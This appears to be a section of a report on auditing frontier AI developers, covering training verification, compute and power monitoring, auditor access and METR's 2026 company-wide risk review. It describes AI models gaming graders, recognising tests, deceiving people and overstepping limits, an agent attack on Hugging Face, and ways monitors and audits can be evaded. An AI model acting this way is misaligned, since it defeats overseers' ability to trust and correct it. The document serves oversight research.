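Their first idea was to stop the developer from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data, a freedom that had weakened proof-of-learning. Instead, the developer hashes its entire dataset and uses the result to generate both. Changing even one bit of the data then produces a completely different order. To pass off a false dataset, a developer would have to find one whose hash happened to generate an order that fitted the real checkpoints, and it could do no better than guess.

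The other check relies on a temporary drop in a model's error on examples it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measured this by subtracting the model's error on a training example from its average error on text it never trained on. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then shrinks. An auditor can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this jump for the data that the developer says came just before it. When 1% of the examples were tested, the new checks took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

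The researchers tested the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and also on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion. When they joined two separate runs and presented them as one, the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data from before the join. Checkpoints made by blending two others, with no training in between, also failed the test. The method could also detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, though it looked weaker towards the end of training.

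Secret additions to the training data are a harder problem, and probably the one that matters most in a safety audit. An auditor cannot test whether a model remembers a document that the developer never disclosed, but re-running the affected segment of training can reveal the addition. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to a segment, and re-running it on the declared data produced weights measurably far from the reported ones. However, the auditor has to pick that segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. They also could not detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, when these were planted with a small amount of data.

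*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that catches such additions more reliably. At every update, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result to make a fingerprint. A program running beside the training signs each fingerprint, together with a hash of the data used, and adds it to a hash chain. The program also repeats a random 1% of the updates as training proceeds, so the trainer doesn't need to store a large archive of checkpoints. A verifier can check the chain afterwards with far less computing power than the training took.

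Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests, on two-chip training runs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. If auditors rely on replay alone, the sampling formula applies again. Repeating 1% of the updates gives a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 299 of them, but only about a 10% chance if the trainer falsified ten.

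A bigger problem is that a frontier developer might be able to defeat this scheme. Liu and Sharma let the trainer control the training script, data, memory and storage, but they assume that it cannot copy or tamper with the small program that signs the chain. In their practical version, that program is protected mainly by making its code deliberately hard to understand. This seems reasonable for academic leaderboards, for which they built it, but a company with some of the world's best engineers and complete control of its own machines is much better placed to break that protection.

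Reinforcement learning poses another difficulty because the model produces much of its own data during training. Choi and colleagues' protocol needs the whole dataset before training starts, and they say it does not apply to reinforcement learning. If the developer had kept the transcripts, the scores and the exact weights, an auditor could still repeat individual updates to test whether those transcripts and scores led to those weights. This would not show that the scores came from the declared reward rules, so the auditor would also have to re-run the scoring code.

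### Checking which model wrote an output

A deployment log might record an approved model when staff actually used a more capable one, or one without its safety training. To test this, the auditor can run the approved model on a sample of the logged inputs.

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, but the randomness comes from a sequence of numbers that a computer can regenerate from a short starting value, called a seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this to look for thieves who smuggle a model's weights out through its answers. The same check would serve an auditor:

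1. The auditor loads the weights that the developer says it used, along with the logged input and seed.
2. The model predicts the first token of the answer, and the auditor compares the prediction with the log.
3. The auditor then feeds in the logged token, whether or not it matched, and moves on to the next one. Otherwise a single mismatch would throw off everything after it.
4. At the end, the auditor counts how many tokens agree.

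Because the whole answer is already known, the model can make all these predictions in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. If the log is accurate, nearly every token should match the model's prediction. A different model would produce more mismatches, though a closely related one might produce only slightly more and take a larger sample to detect.

Rounding also causes variation here. According to *DiFR* (2025), much of it comes from how many requests the server is handling at once. Engineers can remove this source of variation on fixed hardware by using software whose arithmetic does not depend on the number of requests, and the auditor can then require an exact match. A company that serves its models from several kinds of chip with different software can promise only an approximate match.

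Agents are harder to replay because they use outside inputs that can change between the original run and the re-run, such as web pages. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording these inputs during the original run and supplying the recorded versions in the re-run. For steps that still vary, the checker repeats the step several times and uses the median difference from the record, since one unusual result could cause an accurate log to be rejected or a false one to be accepted. As the title suggests, more repetitions will not correct for a wrongly chosen threshold.

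A perfect match when the model is rerun shows only that this model would give this answer to this input. A developer could make up a harmless prompt, run it through the approved model and log the genuine answer. It could also invent the recorded web page. For an agent's most serious actions, the other party's records are often better evidence, such as those kept by the operator of a server that the agent contacted.

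### Looking for work that nobody declared

The main tool for finding undeclared training runs is compute accounting, the AAL-3 check introduced earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as showing that too little computing capacity is left over for a violation.

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity of 100,000 chips over 90 days | 216 |
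| Declared training runs | 90 |
| Declared use by customers and staff | 70 |
| Declared experiments | 30 |
| Repairs and idle time | 16 |
| Unexplained | 10 |

The missing 10 million chip-hours are less than 5% of the capacity, but they are enough for a large training run. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, they allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. So although a gap of under 5% would be a good result in many kinds of accounting, the auditor needs a far smaller gap here or a good explanation for this one.

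The declared figures are uncertain too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Such repetition is normal engineering, but here it adds half the declared total. Counting chip-hours helps because it includes the time spent on repeated calculations. But the developer could overstate how many hours a legitimate run took and use the surplus for something else. An auditor who is already re-running segments can guard against this by timing them.

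The capacity figure should come from outside the company where possible. Chip sellers have records of what they delivered. When the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider can send copies of its bills straight to the auditor, much as banks confirm a company's balance to its financial auditor. These bills show how many chips the developer rented and for how long, though usually not what it ran on them. The method also fails if the developer has machines the auditor does not know about, perhaps through an affiliate or in another country, which is why Shavit wanted a directory of chip owners.

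Auditors can use electricity data to check a developer's computing without relying on its own logs. The total on the power bill gives them only a loose upper limit on how much computing a dishonest operator could have done, but they can learn more from how power use varies from second to second. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't show this regular pattern.

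Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that beat in the power draw of a whole data centre. The beat drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so they adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a drifting signal. When the operator made no effort to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a site declared to be serving users only, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A meter taking two readings a second was enough.

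They also tested eight ways of disguising the signal, and only one gave much protection against detection. In its strongest form it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but watching for a whole day still caught 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, a model trained this way also needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality, and one trained with another version of the disguise needed 267% more.

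The detection tests used only simulated power data, and the part of the simulation that represents serving users has not been checked against real measurements. Other workloads with regular power use can also look like training. For audits of frontier developers, the most important limitation is probably that the meter detects training of any kind. At a site where the company openly trains models every day, an auditor would learn nothing new from a regular pattern in the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues say that identifying the run or its size would take other evidence. The method is suited to a data centre that the developer says it uses only to serve customers.

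Sensors closer to the chip work better but are harder to install. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports 23.4 hours of recordings from a sensor around a chip's power cable. A program learned what the permitted work looked like, then flagged anything that differed. It caught all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with permitted work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, so a large site would need some way to combine their readings. The auditor also has to supervise the initial recording from which the program learns what is normal. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may later miss the same activity and show no sign of trouble.

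### What has been tried at frontier scale

None of the published tests of these methods comes near the size of a frontier developer's operations.

| Method | Source | Largest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay across different chips | Srivastava and colleagues | A model with 117 million weights |
| Memory tests of the declared data | Choi and colleagues | A model with 1 billion weights |
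| A fingerprint of every update, with random replay | Liu and Sharma | A model with 2 billion weights |
| Data-centre power meter | Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated data centre |
| Sensor on a chip's power cable | *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | 23.4 hours of recordings |

Liu and Sharma say that theirs is the first practical system of its kind to reach a billion weights. The trillion-weight model in the cost estimates above is about 500 times the size of their largest, and training it would involve thousands of chips, with failures and restarts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cryptographic proof of training as still "requires R&D". Compute accounting faces fewer technical obstacles, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives it medium feasibility within a year, though this is a forecast, not a trial result.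 In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect auditors to be able to rule out serious deception only at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

Committing to records by hashing them is routine and costs almost nothing compared with training, but it is the one part of the process that cannot be done later. An auditor can re-run a segment years afterward, with better tools than exist now, provided that the developer kept the files and lodged their hashes at the time. If the developer did not lodge the hashes, better tools will not show whether somebody edited the files in between.

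## How the auditor's access changes what an audit can find

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish the main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access (to inputs and outputs only) and white-box access (to weights and internal activity) are familiar from the Assurance Levels. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

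| Access | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model explain how to make a certain weapon when asked in a certain way? | Is there an input nobody has tried that would set off a hidden behaviour? |
| White-box | Does a little further training bring out a dangerous ability the model doesn't normally show? | Did the developer know of that ability before staff began using the model? |
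| Outside-the-box | Did the declared training data include instructions for making the weapon? | How would the model answer a request that appears in no record? |

A harmful answer in a black-box test shows that the model can give one. A test that finds no harmful answers is much weaker evidence that it can't, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They compare black-box testing to judging a piece of software without reading its code. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

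Outside-the-box access is separate from the other two kinds, not a further step beyond them. An auditor can have the documents without being able to query the model, or have the weights without seeing the code or data that produced them. For a retrospective audit, the documents may well matter more, because the weights don't record who used the model or who approved its use. Even perfect tools for reading the weights would not show whether staff started using the model before the risk assessment was finished.

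### A finer scale

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and the time an evaluator gets. They combine these into three Access Levels (AL), which are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels described earlier. Each level includes everything in the one before.

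| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to checkpoints and versions without safety training, with chains of thought | Standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Tool configurations, sampling settings, descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 |
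| AL3 | Internal activity, full control over fine-tuning, direct access to safety filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 |

AL2 is a form of grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's inner workings but can still save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a model would answer a question with one forbidden token once in 10,000 attempts. By the sampling formula in the previous section, an auditor who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that token. An auditor who can read the probability of every possible next token can find it with one query.

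Evaluators have often had less time than AL1 offers. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box testing on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

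This scheme is for testing dangerous capabilities before a release, so it only partly fits retrospective audits. Even AL3 doesn't include compute records, staff messages or logs of what the company's own agents did. Time should be less of a problem for a retrospective audit, though, because no product launch has to wait for the auditor to finish.

### Experiments on how much access matters

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors searched a language model for an objective that the researchers had hidden in it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to black-box queries did not.

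This is direct evidence that access can decide whether an audit succeeds. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference. This matters because a developer might agree to share one and refuse the other. The game also guaranteed that there was something to find, whereas a real auditor who finds nothing has to decide how long to keep looking.

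Goyal and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment, in which they varied model access, the number of queries and computing power together. Their method has these steps:

1. Choose an audit question to which the researchers already know the answer.
2. Train a probe, a small neural network that plays the auditor, to answer it from whatever information the auditor would have.
3. Repeat this for many combinations of access (*ℓ*), queries (*n*) and probe size (*p*), where probe size stands for computing power.
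4. For each combination, keep the best score of any probe design, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*).
5. Draw level curves, which join the combinations with equal scores, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height.

The auditor can trade access for queries, or queries for access, if a level curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries. More queries make no difference if the curve runs parallel to the query axis. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points and tried the method on three tasks.

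| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

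In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them has little need to look inside the classifier.

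The second task imitated a developer who cheats during an audit. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the classifier's raw numerical output, by another 0.06 with the last layer of the classifier's internal activity and by 0.05 with the first layer. The middle layer added almost nothing.

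The lie-detection tests used transcripts in which language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In these tests, extra transcripts could partly make up for a lack of internal activity, and vice versa. On average, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single layer scored 0.92. At around that score, adding one layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Reaching 0.98 took both the extra transcripts and the layer. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results also varied across the four models. With the text alone, the average score was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and on Mistral extra transcripts could make up for having no internal activity.

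Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access do not seem to substitute for one another. Their example was backdoors, which are very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. The two papers disagree less than they appear to. More queries can extract the information an auditor wants only if the outputs contain it, and in the cheating task they did not.

### How far the results apply to a company

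The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, had three small internal layers, and were trained on synthetic data. Frontier models are much larger and more varied, so the exact exchange rates are unlikely to carry over to them, but the reason black-box access failed in the cheating task probably still applies.

The lie-detection results look more relevant because they come from real language models, but the probes did badly on lies unlike those in their training data. With full access and the most transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. The probes for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. More access or more data sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the probe had learned details peculiar to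 its training examples. An auditor looking for misconduct that nobody has labelled in advance should probably expect a score closer to 0.67.

Goyal and colleagues also define "compute" and "data" narrowly. Compute is the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, whereas a company's auditor would need computing power to re-run training or search millions of transcripts. Data is the number of responses from the model, so it excludes emails, approvals and interviews. They suggest extending the method to documents and logs, but it can only score an auditor when the researchers know the truth. They can create 1,500 classifiers with known faults, but nobody has a collection of frontier companies with known secrets on which to train an auditor. I would therefore use the study to argue against audit rules that cover only access, but not to decide how much of each resource to require.

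### What a saved checkpoint adds

A log shows only what a model did in the situations that arose, but an auditor with a saved checkpoint can test the same model in new ones.

Auditors may be able to detect scheming in earlier checkpoints that they would miss in the final model. In *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses carefully when to scheme and investigators also cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A checkpoint from halfway through training might not yet meet both conditions. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but considers it likely that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards.

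Apollo has since tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, according to a digest of AI news by MINT Research. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, a late checkpoint favoured what its grader would reward over what its developer wanted 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. A single scenario from a run without safety training is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that an outside evaluator can measure such a change between checkpoints. The method required fine-tuning the checkpoints on made-up documents, which an auditor could not have done with logs alone.

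The developer can run a fixed set of the auditor's tests and send back the results, or let the auditor query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct queries because the auditor can follow up on a strange answer. Either way, the tests show only how a checkpoint behaves on the auditor's tasks. The auditor needs the training transcripts and scores to establish whether the checkpoint behaved the same way on its real training tasks, where good scores would have reinforced the behaviour.

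The data can also help show whether the model learned to misbehave from one faulty dataset or from pressure across hundreds of training environments, which would be much harder to fix. To limit what the developer has to disclose, Apollo suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the data used between them.

Even all the data would not show how the developer reacted to what it saw. Suppose engineers notice alarming chains of thought, train the model on nicer-looking ones, and do this again each time the problem returns. Each correction may be sensible, but together they come close to training the model to hide its reasoning. Apollo therefore wants developers to record each intervention and what prompted it, and to show the record to outside reviewers. An investigation may not cover this stage. According to MINT Research, the agreed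 scope of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack (discussed in a later section) excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

An old checkpoint may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem mentioned earlier. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead an evaluator. The model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act more safely and cooperatively than it would in real use.

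*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts evaluation awareness at 1 to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in a later experimental model. Some models searched for the file containing the grading program and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Awareness also seems to affect behaviour. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed awareness and decreased when they added it. So a model may behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test.

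This has already limited at least one outside evaluation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which says Apollo received an early checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

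An auditor cannot solve this by asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, because the question itself suggests that it is, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Examining the model's internal activity might avoid the problem, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for white-box access on these grounds. Apollo would be among the organisations given this access, but the argument seems sound to me. The main doubt is whether the tools are good enough, given how badly the lie detectors above handled unfamiliar lies.

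Records of real work probably suffer less from this problem. Auditors could also use those records to build more realistic tests, by starting a checkpoint partway through a real session and seeing what it does next. This method would need testing too, because a model might still notice that the tools had changed or the web pages were out of date.

### Trade secrets, user data and weights

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, and that someone who reviews several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Wider access also adds to the privacy risks described earlier, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's controls. Arranging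 safe access takes time from staff who may have little experience of it.

OpenAI gives a more practical reason in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For some large worst-case experiments, it had outsiders review its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests, because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That may have been the best use of the outsiders' time, but reviewers who only read a developer's results cannot tell whether the developer left some out.

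The danger to the weights is probably the easiest to reduce. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their comparison of techniques, the auditor loses only the ability to copy the weights.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, and Apollo distinguishes two kinds. Some information, such as training data or chains of thought, is valuable to a rival mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can send out. Other secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, fit into a few sentences. An auditor who has understood one will remember it whatever the network controls, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and chip manufacturers already handle secrets of this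 sort. Apollo also suggests practising on an older training run, whose methods are less valuable to competitors. Retrospective audits generally share this advantage.

### Working on premises and through approved queries

The simplest way to keep information inside a company is to bring the auditor there. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares this with how the US government gives researchers access to sensitive statistics. A vetted researcher enters a secure building without any electronics, writes code on a computer there and submits it. After the researcher leaves, staff run the code, review the results and only then send them on. An AI developer could adopt the same security but give its staff less control over the results, so that the auditor is more independent.

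OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, proposes a remote alternative:

1. The developer loads its real logs, data or models onto a server, along with fake versions in the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the fakes and uses them to write and test a program that answers an audit question.
3. The developer reads the program and decides whether to allow it.
4. If it agrees, the program runs on the real material and the auditor receives only the answer.

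This could work well for user data. An auditor could ask how many conversations included a certain kind of request without reading any of them. It suits investigations less well, because investigators often don't know what to ask until they have browsed the records. The developer also sees each question in advance and can refuse it, so auditors could reasonably insist on publishing the number of refusals. They would also need to check the server's contents against hashes lodged earlier, since even a correct program gives a false answer if the logs have been doctored.

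### The 2026 enclave pilot

Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. A developer that sees the questions may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is an area of a computer that encrypts its contents in memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read them. The chip holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a hash of the enclave's software. Each party can check the signature and the hash before sending in anything confidential.

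*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the first use of this method to protect both a proprietary frontier-class model and another organisation's private test. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and cheap by the company's standards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied unused questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from AILuminate, a private benchmark. The model's weights and the encrypted questions went into an enclave on Google's cloud. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

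A 2024 rehearsal had used much less sensitive material. Trask and colleagues report that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute worked with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot was real progress, since Brundage and colleagues still listed confidential evaluation at scale as a research priority in January 2026.

It also fell short of the design in several ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The design let each side hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody could check all of it in this way, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and confirm that the copy was identical.

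A more basic weakness was that Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider colludes with the chip manufacturer, but here Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An auditor who suspected Google of cheating would want another company to host the enclave, or at least to verify the report.

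The pilot used a single graphics chip, but larger models would need many connected enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from the chip's manufacturer, and found that legal agreements and code review were the bigger burden. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public cannot judge the audit's findings.

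A larger limitation for retrospective audits is that the evaluators had only black-box access, although under very good security. They asked the model questions and received answers, but did not examine its internal activity, its training data or the company's logs. Enclaves could in principle be used for these as well. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an enclave in which an AI system carries out the audit, so that a vendor does not have to disclose its trade secrets. The design still relied on outside AI services, though the paper predicts that providers will offer models that can run confidentially. A developer would presumably want such a model in place before letting the system read its training code.

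An enclave's signed hash proves which software was running, but not that the weights loaded into it belong to the model that staff used six months earlier. To establish that, the auditor would have to hash the weights inside the enclave and compare the result with a hash the developer filed at the time.

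## How periodic reviews of whole companies have worked

The enclave pilot let outsiders question one small model. METR, an evaluation organisation, has piloted a much broader review of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI inside their companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) gives the results. The review, in which all four companies took part, examined the risk from misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that act against the intentions of the people they work for.

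### From private evidence to a public report

METR assessed the companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published its report on 19 May. The work had these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was progressing.
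3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, the public report runs to more than 300 pages.

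Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally eight days into the assessment window and announced it three weeks after the window closed. METR has not said whether it tested the model, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But the companies had to share the most capable internal models they had at the time, so a review on these terms can cover a model the public does not yet know about.

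### Why METR assessed companies

Testing a model reveals little about what it could do inside the company without being stopped or caught, because that depends on the permissions staff give it and on who monitors it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of access to model weights, which two people have to approve at Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent acting through one employee's account therefore could not get the weights without involving somebody else. An evaluator with access only to the model would have no way of knowing this.

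The other reason is timing, since a company can change its monitoring or give its agents wider permissions at any time and has no reason to wait for a product launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, argues that a periodic review of a company is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than the usual review of one model at its public release.

METR published a single verdict on all four companies and says it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Readers learn that the quality of monitoring varied, but not which company's was worst. The private reports may well be more useful on this point, but only to the companies.

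### How METR reached its judgement

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

| | Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could complete software projects that take people days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
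| Motive | Might agents attempt such actions? | Incidents in public documents, incidents that companies reported privately, cheating in METR's own tests | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to seem to have finished them |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Tests of how well models did without written reasoning, companies' descriptions of their monitoring, a trial of Anthropic's monitors from the inside | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could fail against a capable opponent |

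The evidence of motive is easy to overstate. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task, but METR had made that task very hard, and companies report far less cheating in their own tests. Cheating is relevant to rogue deployments because an agent with a limited computing budget might take more than its allowance to finish a task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks that measure how readily a model misbehaves, which seems right to me given how often models now recognise a test.

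The most direct evidence on opportunity came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but nobody was monitoring his notes and brainstorming, which a model would have to do in its chain of thought. METR judges that monitors reading those notes would have caught him almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to get past the monitors as he did. Rein also built a set of 32 attack plans, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

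A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity, so a serious weakness in any one of them limits the danger. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

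So the reassuring half of the verdict depends mainly on the agents' lack of skill, since METR found neither their behaviour nor the monitoring good enough to rely on. It also assumes that the company would notice something and investigate. A verdict of this kind goes out of date quickly, because skill is the part most likely to change, and METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, four months after the review period ended, and the investigation of that incident was separate.

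### How far it was an audit

The pilot fits this report's definition of a retrospective audit. But METR says it "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and the pilot's terms confirm this.

Until a company approved the disclosure of non-public information, it could leave without anyone announcing it. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently have read an unfavourable report and then left. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth started and dropped out. If the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

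The companies could also remove or anonymise any of their own non-public information. METR said in a published redaction statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, no participant had removed information that was important to the report's conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

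METR also held back by choice. It needs good relations with the companies to get access, and says this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It disputed relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is good practice, but METR may have required stronger proof of unflattering claims than of flattering ones, and readers cannot check whether it did.

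Much of the evidence consisted of the companies' answers to METR's questions, which METR could verify only in part. One example is the evidence for the claim that monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning. The companies gave METR information about their models' architecture, which implied that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR partly tested this by measuring the models' performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but METR would have needed the training records to check that. Even if the statement was true, it would not rule out accidents such as the error that exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought to its scoring code.

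Most of this looks like AAL-1 work under the AI Assurance Levels described earlier. Rein's three weeks inside Anthropic went deeper, but they covered one company and happened because an Anthropic employee had separately proposed the collaboration.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these terms. Companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, whereas some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR calls the pilot an excellent step towards a repeatable model, and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what developers disclose to the assessor and the public. I find this persuasive as a defence of running the pilot, but it gives outsiders weaker grounds for confidence that the companies told METR everything.

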